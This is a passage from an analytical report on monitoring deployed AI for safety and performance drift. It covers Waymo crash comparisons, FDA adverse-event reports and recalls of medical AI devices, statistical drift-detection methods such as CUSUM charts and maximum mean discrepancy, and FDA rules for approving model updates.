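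Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo shows its confidence intervals on charts. The intervals below are rough calculations from its published figures and account only for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
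|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles.

Waymo made the comparison itself, using methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It counts the crashes it reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human rate comes from police records in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without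 this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The comparison leaves out freeways, so a crash in a freeway construction zone would not count. It also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the human group. Including them is reasonable for estimating Waymo's effect on road safety today, but the result doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

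IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers using the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. It removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. Of the remaining 736 crashes, it kept only the 22% that it judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. These included 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to the company's own figure.

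Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where its cars had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both could be right.

Eric Teoh, who led the study, called the results encouraging. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

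### Whether the crash rate has changed

Waymo's injury crash rate was 85% below the human rate through October 2023 and is 82% below it now, which is no real evidence of a change. Waymo's reported rate rose from 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' earlier study, to 0.67 now. The human rate used for comparison also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, as Waymo entered new areas and changed its method. The earlier Waymo figure represents only about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2.

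Subtracting one cumulative total from the next gives an estimate of Waymo's injury-crash rate for a recent quarter. EVwire reports that through March 2026, Waymo had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. By June the difference was 841. If Waymo did not revise its earlier data, it had between 23 and 33 injury crashes in those three months, compared with about 160 expected for human drivers. That is an 80% to 86% reduction, so Waymo's rate relative to human drivers seems to have stayed about the same.

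Three months can include more than one release, though, and the public data don't show which release each car was running. Waymo says it pools releases because smaller groups of miles give less statistical power. That is fair, since six weeks of driving can reveal only large changes in the injury rate. Researchers can compare longer periods using the older data that Waymo (2025) links to in its release notes, but they have to allow for changes in Waymo's methods.

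### How a pooled rate can hide a bad release

Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles and had 168 injury crashes. It then drives 24 million miles on a new software release, which would take about six weeks at Waymo's pace. It has the 16 injury crashes expected at the earlier rate, plus six more because a new fault makes cars misjudge the length of vehicles towing trailers.

| | Earlier releases | New release | All miles together |
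|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 250 million | 24 million | 274 million |
| Injury crashes | 168 | 22 | 190 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Reduction compared with human drivers | 82% | 76% | 82% |

The new release has a 36% higher injury rate than earlier releases, but the headline reduction is still 82%. Analyzing the new release separately would help only a little, because even if the underlying rate had not changed, 22 or more crashes would occur by chance about one time in ten.

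The fault becomes obvious if someone counts crashes with trailers separately. Suppose the earlier releases had two of these crashes in 250 million miles, and the new one has had six in 24 million. If the release had made no difference, the chance that at least six of the eight would happen in its miles would be about one in 90,000. That is low enough to take seriously even if an analyst had checked 100 kinds of crash for anything unusual.

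This check requires the software version and a description of each crash, two of the fields that companies can withhold. Waymo's public data do separate broad types of crash, and its results differ a lot between them. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections is 96% below the human rate, compared with only 48% below for rear-end crashes.

A fault with no reported collisions, like Waymo's school-bus fault, would not affect any of these figures.

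### Adverse-event reports about medical AI

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 adverse-event reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood glucose meter. The researchers warn that these counts don't show that the two products are bad, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often people used each device.

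Many of the adverse-event reports have little to do with AI. Of 266 reports filed between 2015 and October 2021, 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine, and most of the problems were mechanical or electrical. In 25 reports, the main problem was an algorithm's inaccurate results. User mistakes made up only 7% of the reports, but more than half of those mistakes led to harm, compared with 13% of device problems.

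Experts often can't tell from a report whether AI was to blame. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classified 108 of 429 reports as possibly related to AI, and another 148 as too vague to judge. A later Reuters investigation, in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports about AI devices from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

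None of these counts gives the number of models that became less accurate over time, and the reports would be a poor source for it. In Babic and colleagues' sample, all 943 reports lacked the event's location and 32% lacked its date. Without those details, researchers can't check whether failures became more common after an update or at hospitals with a new scanner.

### Recalls of medical AI

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, or about 6%. It attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, but that category includes devices that were inaccurate from the start as well as any that got worse.

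Clear cases of poor diagnostic accuracy seem to be rare. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) give examples of why 40 devices were recalled. One device had low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment, though they don't say whether its sensitivity had fallen since release. The other reasons include flipped images, lost data and a probe handle that could crack.

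*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls. Software changes were the official cause of only seven, or about 4%. That figure should be treated as a minimum, because another 68 recalls were attributed to "software design", which could include flaws introduced by an update, and 37 were still under investigation.

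Recalls tend to come early. Based on Lee and colleagues' figures, about 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year of clearance, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that. If drift caused many recalls, they would probably become more common as devices aged. The pattern fits better with faults present at launch or introduced by an early update. Drift could still be common, though, because it may not lead to a recall. The figures also exclude software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so they may miss some faults that makers fixed.

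Adverse-event reports often give no public warning of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with 903 AI devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. The researchers matched records by device and maker name, so they may have missed some.

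### Why drift rarely becomes a report

The FDA's system works best when a single event is clearly a failure, such as a monitor that doesn't sound an alarm. A wrong prediction is harder to classify. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%, but the patient turns out to be healthy. The model hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 such patients have the disease, the model is miscalibrated, but nobody would discover this from one patient.

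The same problem arises with missed cases. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, so it misses 20 of every 100 ill patients instead of 10. A doctor who comes across one of the 20 cannot tell whether the old model would have missed that patient too, because every miss looks like one of the errors the maker said to expect. *AEGIS* similarly explains that gradual degradation does not count as a reportable event.

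Doctors also have little reason to report a tool that has merely stopped being useful. Babic and colleagues suggest that they may just ignore it.

### A surgical navigation system before and after AI

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a route between two points.

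The Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News compared reports to the FDA from before and after AI was added to TruDi. The FDA received seven malfunction reports and one injury report in the roughly three years TruDi was sold without AI. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries.

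Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any of the alleged injuries.

Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but there are several possible explanations. Surgeons may have used TruDi much more. If they went from 1,000 operations a year to 9,000, for example, the number of reports per operation would have hardly changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report more, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The reports are unconfirmed, and the people who filed them may be wrong about what happened. When Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms, it concluded that the device had missed only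 one.

A software change caused at least one fault in TruDi. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers version 2.3.1, which could show the tip of a particular surgical scraper in the wrong place. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change", and the remedy was version 2.3.2. The record does not mention AI. An update could therefore have led to some of the later reports without any fault in the machine learning, but public evidence doesn't connect this recall to any of the injuries.

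To settle the question, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version and the system's logs from the operations that went wrong. If the error rate per operation rose when Acclarent added the AI, and the logs showed that the AI had supplied the wrong position, that would be strong evidence that the AI was at fault. A higher rate alone would not be enough, because Acclarent may have changed other parts of the software at the same time.

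### Crashes and missed diagnoses

A crash is usually obvious at once. The car's sensors record it, the other people involved know about it, and the company must legally report it if it is serious enough. A missed diagnosis may not be discovered until the patient becomes ill, which in the Norwegian mammography study could be up to two years after screening. If the patient moves away or dies of something else, it may never be discovered.

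A medical AI error enters the adverse-event records only if someone discovers it, connects it to the model and reports it. Suppose an update makes a screening model miss 20 more cancers a year. Doctors find half of them within two years, check what the model said in a fifth of those cases, and report a tenth of the errors they discover. The expected number of reports is 0.2, so the 20 missed cancers would probably produce none. These percentages are invented, but each step seems likely to lose a large share of the cases.

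False alarms are easier to notice than missed cases, because doctors see every patient the model flags. A rise in flags can also show up before anyone knows who is ill, as it did within about two weeks in the London mammography study. A change that makes a model flag too few patients is more dangerous but attracts less attention, because it can look like a welcome fall in workload.

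## How well monitoring methods detect a change

Doctors rarely report a model that is slowly getting worse, so hospitals have to look for the change themselves. They can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs, or its true performance, which is how often the outputs turn out to be right. Guan and colleagues describe all three methods as ways to compare recent data with data from a reference period, but the recent data for each become available at very different times.

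| What staff monitor | When they have the data | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as ages, blood results or image brightness | At once | A new link between the inputs and the outcome |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | At once | Errors that hardly affect the totals |
| True performance, such as sensitivity | After diagnosis, which can take years | Harm during the wait, and changes in small groups |

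Output monitoring can miss a serious problem. Suppose a breast screening service reads 1,000 mammograms a week, 8 of them from women with cancer, and its model flags 5% of the women. If the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it flags 0.8 fewer women with cancer each week, so the share of women flagged falls from 5% to 4.92%. Chance alone typically moves that weekly share by about 0.7 percentage points. Input monitoring would reveal the problem only if its cause also changed the images.

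A hospital that uses prediction alignment, which holds the flag rate steady, would have to monitor the raw scores instead.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

For a single input, such as a blood result, a standard method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

1. Take a sample of patients from the reference period and a sample of recent patients.
2. For every possible result, work out what share of each sample is at or below it.
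3. Find the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap is larger than chance would produce 5% of the time. For two large samples of n patients each, that is about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n).

To trigger an alarm, the gap has to exceed 13.6 percentage points with 200 patients in each sample, but only 1.9 points with 10,000. A small clinic could therefore miss a substantial change, while a large hospital gets alarms about trivial ones.

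An image contains too many numbers to test one at a time. Researchers usually run each image through a neural network that reduces it to a short list of numbers, then compare the lists using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, this is

discrepancy = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

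If nothing has changed, an old image and a new one are on average as similar as two old ones, so the discrepancy is close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, analysts mix the two samples, split them at random and recalculate it. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) used 999 random splits, with 200 chest X-rays in each sample. If 9 of those splits had a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be (1 + 9) ÷ (1 + 999), or 1%.

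### Charting the flag rate

A control chart needs only a daily count of flags. Staff estimate the usual flag rate, p, from a period when the model worked well, and set limits at

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of patients a day. If the screening service reads 200 mammograms a day and usually flags 10, the chart raises an alarm at 20 or more. If the call-back rate triples, as it roughly did in Scotland after the mammography update, the model will flag about 30 women a day. The chart then has about a 98% chance of an alarm on the first day. False alarms would occur only about once every 17 months.

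The same chart is slow to detect small changes. If the call-back rate rises from 5% to 6%, each day has less than a 2% chance of reaching the limit, and detection takes about 11 weeks on average. The chart treats each day separately, so many days slightly above normal don't add up to an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − target − allowance)

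Here x(t) is the number of flags on day t, and S starts at zero. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the maximum stops a run of quiet days from hiding a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when S goes above a limit. With a target of 10 flags, an allowance of 1.5 and a limit of 14, it might run like this:

| Day | Flags | Flags − 11.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
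| 2 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 15 | +3.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 16 | +4.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 14 | +2.5 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 13 | +1.5 | 14.5 (alarm) |

No single day came near 20 flags. With these settings, the CUSUM would take an average of about four weeks to detect a rise from 5% to 6%, instead of 11, and false alarms would be about as rare. To detect a fall as well, staff would need a second chart that adds up shortfalls.

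In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a public collection of mammograms. They charted the share that a model marked as negative, which can be measured without knowing the patients' diagnoses. When that share shifted abruptly by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the change in five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms.

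Detecting a change in five days is fast, but a change of 1.5 standard deviations can be big. At 40 mammograms a day, one of the volumes considered, it would mean that a model that usually flags 10% of women starts flagging about 17%. The test also used a sudden shift, which is easier to detect than a gradual one.

A CUSUM can also allow for a changing mix of patients. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, first estimated how likely each chest X-ray was to get a positive result, given the patient's age and sex. An unexpected positive then counts for more than an expected one. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result, each positive adds 0.60 to the CUSUM when its expected probability was 10%, but only 0.29 when it was 50%.

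Researchers tried the monitoring system at two NHS trusts on stored X-rays and two commercial models, and found few signs of drift. No vendor updated its model during the study. The trial therefore showed that the system's charts can run inside a hospital, but not how well they detect a real problem. One trust's results for inputs and outputs were missing because the monitoring platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. Several of the researchers worked for the platform's maker.

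### Waiting for diagnoses

Only diagnoses can show directly that sensitivity has fallen. The number of confirmed cancers needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is about

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The first constant limits false alarms to 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires 69 cancers, of which the model would miss about 14 instead of 7. At 8 cancers a week, the screening service would need about nine weeks to reach that number.

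Detecting a fall to 85% would take 253 cancers, or about 32 weeks. Detecting the larger fall in a group with a tenth of the cancers would take about 86 weeks.

These figures count only the time until enough women with cancer have been screened. The wait is longer for interval cancers, which made up about a fifth of the cancers in the Norwegian mammography study. A screening service that leaves them out gets a result sooner but ignores the cases where a better model could help most.

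### Using language models to label cases

Hospitals could get labels faster by extracting them from radiologists' reports. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this for a commercial model that detects bleeding in the skull. Nine language models read the reports of 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals and recorded whether each report described a bleed.

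Radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the language models' majority vote differed from the bleeding detector's result. They found 236 reports (14%) too vague or incomplete to classify. Some language models mistook scalp bruises for bleeding inside the skull.

The detector's measured performance depended on which language models supplied the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.52 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 with the majority vote of all nine models. The detector and the scans were identical, so a hospital that switched from GPT-4o's labels to the majority vote could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the detector.

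Small labelling errors can have a large effect on the detector's apparent sensitivity because bleeds are uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the detector finds 45 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If the language model correctly labels every real bleed but also labels 1% of the other scans as bleeds, the detector's apparent sensitivity falls from 90% to 76%. An update to the language model that introduced such errors could be mistaken for a decline in the detector's performance.

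The radiologists had also seen the detector's results before writing their reports. If they tended to agree with it, the labels would make the detector look better than it was, a problem Flanders and colleagues acknowledge. Hospitals could reduce it by having someone read a random sample of scans without seeing the detector's results, but this would bring back much of the work the language models were supposed to save.

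### How input tests did on real changes

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment, with 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario and a model for detecting 14 findings. The model's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data after a delay.

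The researchers also created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. When they increased the share of men, the test detected a 40% increase with 4,000 X-rays but found no significant change with 500. A large hospital can collect 4,000 X-rays within days, but a small one may need months.

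Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect data drift. But a hospital mainly wants to know whether patients are at risk, and a stable AUC is some evidence that they are not. The evidence is incomplete because an average over 14 findings can hide a problem with one of them. In some of the artificial shifts, scores for individual diseases moved noticeably while the averages changed by less than 3%.

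Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor worked in four steps:

1. Train a neural network on older records to predict the outcome.
2. Run older and newer patients through it, and keep only its outputs.
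3. Compare the two sets of outputs using the maximum mean discrepancy.
4. Repeat the comparison every day, using the latest 14 days of patients.

A comparison of the whole pandemic period found no shift, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

The monitor also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). For patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 after these changes. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the monitor found no shift. This may be because the new test made little difference to the model's predictions, since a monitor based on outputs can't detect input changes that don't affect them.

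Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm, and reported that this increased the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. That figure is hard to accept because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had an AUC of at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Daily tests also produce many false alarms. At a 5% threshold, about 18 days a year would show a statistically significant change by chance. The study's best results came with a 1% threshold, which would still produce three or four false alarms a year.

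### Changes that hardly matter

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest success of monitoring in real use, at Clalit Health Services in Israel. Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic illnesses will need to go into hospital within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. One input is the latest result of a blood test for LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases.

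In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH testing kit. The model's monitor detected a change in the LDH values by mid-year, and an investigation traced it to the kit. The change was gradual because each patient's LDH value was updated only at their next blood test.

To find out whether the change mattered, Noori and colleagues ran the model on records from the next 18 months, with and without a correction for the new kit. By the end, the predicted risk was off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. LDH had little influence on the predictions. The researchers don't report whether any patient would have been contacted earlier or later because of these errors.

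The alarm was correct, since the LDH values had changed, but the change made little difference to patients. Staff still had to investigate, because the monitor could not distinguish this kit change from one that would have mattered more. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new batches of chemicals and new analysers among the things that can shift laboratory data, so a large hospital could face many such investigations.

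Testing many inputs also causes alarms when nothing has changed. If staff test 48 inputs every month at a 5% threshold, they can expect about 2.4 false alarms a month. Dividing the threshold by 48 reduces this to about one every 20 months, but makes small real changes harder to detect. A hospital can instead focus on the inputs that affect predictions most. It can then check each alarm by running the model with and without a correction, as Noori and colleagues did.

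Badea and colleagues showed in a controlled test that a model's internal numbers can change without affecting its outputs. The last step of the chest X-ray model they tested is a weighted sum of its internal numbers, so some changes to those numbers cancel out. For example, if a score is the first number plus the second, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the score the same. The researchers made six changes of this kind, and every output stayed the same apart from rounding error. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six changes, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

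The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The monitor of internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average shift in predicted probabilities best indicated how much calibration and accuracy together had worsened, but the internal numbers best indicated a fall in AUC. The choice of monitor therefore depends on which kind of decline matters more. Both models had performed below the standard the researchers set in advance, and a better model might give different results.

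### Alarms caused by small samples

Monitoring a model's true performance can also produce false alarms. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system that retrains a medical imaging model if any of several performance measures falls by more than 5%. The system flagged 8 of 18 models. For six of the eight, the "new" data were a random part of the same collection as the test data, so nothing had changed over time.

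A fixed threshold does not account for sample size. If each sample has 100 ill patients and the true sensitivity is 90% in both, a measured fall of more than 5% will occur by chance about one time in seven. Checking several measures makes a false alarm more likely. In this system, a false alarm can also trigger retraining, which could introduce new errors.

A CUSUM can have the same problem if its settings come from too little data. At a hospital in Bern, Switzerland, Noori and colleagues used one to track the difference in AUC between men and women for a model that predicts circulatory failure. The CUSUM briefly reached 0.231, above its limit of 0.225, then fell back. They think small groups of patients caused the alarm. The limit was also unreliable because they had estimated normal variation from only two 18-day periods.

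### Failures in small groups

Monitoring only the overall average can miss a large error that affects few patients. In New York, Noori and colleagues studied a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the 2.9 million predictions, so this error moved the overall average by about 0.02 percentage points.

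Hospitals can check each group separately if they know which groups matter. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that hospitals often don't know this, because nobody has recorded or even identified the characteristics that define a group.

Some failures are present from the first day, so a test for change cannot find them. The Bern model's predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the patient's last blood test was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. This happened even in patients who had circulatory failure within the next eight hours. A falling score could reassure doctors when it reflected only out-of-date data. Earlier tests had reported only a minor effect because they left out moments when important measurements were missing. Noori and colleagues found the problem because the hospital had stored each prediction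 with its inputs and could match it to the patient's outcome.

### The case for two separate tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should use separate tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. In the first test, the default assumption is that the old and new data have the same distribution. In the second, it is that

old performance − new performance ≤ τ

where τ is the largest loss that the hospital is willing to tolerate. If the first test finds a change, staff run the second, and if performance has fallen too far, they look for the patients it affects most.

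The Clalit case supports this distinction. Staff would investigate an alarm from the first test, but would need evidence of harm before retraining the model. Labels are expensive, so it also makes sense to collect them mainly when something appears to have changed.

Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, so a test of the inputs may find nothing. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but it needs labels. A hospital that waits for an input alarm before collecting labels could miss the drift, so it should probably check a small random sample of cases all the time.

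The tolerance also makes the second test slower. The screening service needed 69 cancers to show that sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, but would need about 342, or 43 weeks of screening, to show that it has fallen by more than a tolerance of five percentage points. But without a tolerance, a large hospital would eventually get alarms about losses too small to matter.

Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions has changed across patients. This could show that a model has become worse for older patients and better for younger ones while its average accuracy stayed the same. The test would still need enough labelled cases in each group.

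### Monitoring self-driving cars

Car companies learn of most crashes immediately, but serious crashes are too rare to show whether one release is safer than the last. Companies therefore also use safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to specific safety claims. Each indicator has a limit, and crossing it suggests that the claim may be false.

Suppose a company claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses. Its fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week, and an update raises the number of cars that drive on too early from an average of one a week to five. An alarm set to go off at four or more in a week would have about a 74% chance of going off in the first week after the update. If the rate had not changed, the alarm would still go off about once a year by chance. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus fault in a similar way.

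An indicator like this works only for a problem that someone thought to measure. It is also hard to show that a more general indicator, such as the rate of hard braking, predicts crashes. With about 16 injury crashes per release, chance makes the observed crash rate vary by about 25%. If the true rate varied by 10% between releases, even a perfect indicator would have a correlation of only about 0.37 with the observed rate, but with 12 releases, a correlation must be at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

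Monitors can also detect unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving. One kind of detector, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild images of ordinary roads. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large error serves as a warning. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) tested such detectors in a driving simulator and found that they could predict 77% of the driving failures, up to six seconds ahead.

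Six seconds is long enough for a car to slow down, but the detectors missed nearly a quarter of the failures, and simulated roads are much simpler than real ones. False alarms are also a problem because a car processes so many images. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary image in 1,000 would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Some failures also involve familiar sights, such as a stopped school bus, and the Waymo car that drove into a flood had already detected the water.

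Companies can also run a new version alongside the old one, a method often called shadow mode. Both versions receive the same sensor data, but only the old one controls the car. Engineers then examine the moments when the two versions' outputs differ. Shadow mode might have revealed the school-bus fault before release, because the new version would have output a command to drive on while the old one waited for the bus.

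Shadow mode gives less information about what would have happened next if the new version had been driving. If the new version would change lanes and the old one wouldn't, the car stays in its lane, so the test doesn't show how the new version would have handled the situation after the lane change.

Engineers can explore the consequences of a change by replaying a recorded drive in a simulator with the new version in control. But in a simple replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres a second brakes half a second earlier than it did in the recording, and so stops five metres further back. If the recorded car behind had stopped three metres away, it now hits the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked earlier too. Simulators can make other road users react, but the result then depends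 on how realistic their reactions are.

Agreement with recorded driving can also be a poor guide to safety. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared models' errors on recorded data with how well the same models drove in a simulator. Two models with the same error on the recordings could drive very differently. A tiny steering error repeated in the same direction can take a car off the road, while larger errors to the left and right may cancel out. The researchers found that choosing better recordings and error measures made errors on recorded data a considerably better guide to how well a model drove.

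Both studies used research models far simpler than the software in a current robotaxi. Operators could run a more relevant test by checking whether their indicators, detectors and replays gave any warning of faults that later appeared on the road. They have the recordings and the old software versions, but there seems to be no published test of this kind for a commercial fleet.

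## How updates to medical AI are approved and monitored

When monitoring shows that a medical model has got worse, the maker usually has to change it, and a regulator may have to approve the change first. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes the regulator's dilemma. If the regulator allows only the version it reviewed, the model may go out of date as patients and scanners change. If the regulator lets the model adapt, hospitals may soon be using a product that no regulator has reviewed.

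They argued that this choice misses the main risks, such as drift and instability in the model itself, and called for continuous monitoring. The Scottish mammography case supports their argument, because Mia's call-back rate roughly tripled even though its parameters stayed the same.

### Changes approved in advance

Normally, a manufacturer needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's main alternative is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which Congress wrote into law in 2022. Under a plan, the FDA reviews a list of future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can later make them without applying again.

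FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, including how often it will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance.
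3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA kept the same three parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be selling its device illegally. The 2024 version gives hypothetical examples of changes that an authorised plan would and would not cover.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
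|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original | A new claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

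A plan can also cover new versions of the scanners that supply a model's images. If a US clinic had the same problem as the Scottish one, someone would first have to notice that the call-back rate had jumped, but the maker might then be able to supply a new threshold quickly, provided its plan listed that change.

The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change a device. Its guidance also mentions devices that adapt continuously, so the FDA could in principle approve a continuously learning model.

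Comparing the new version with the original device, as in the intensive-care example, limits bio-creep. The FDA has a similar rule for comparisons between products. Makers get most AI devices onto the US market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application.

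### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve is a model that reads CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and a measure of lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if those are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker.

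| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it left alone, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

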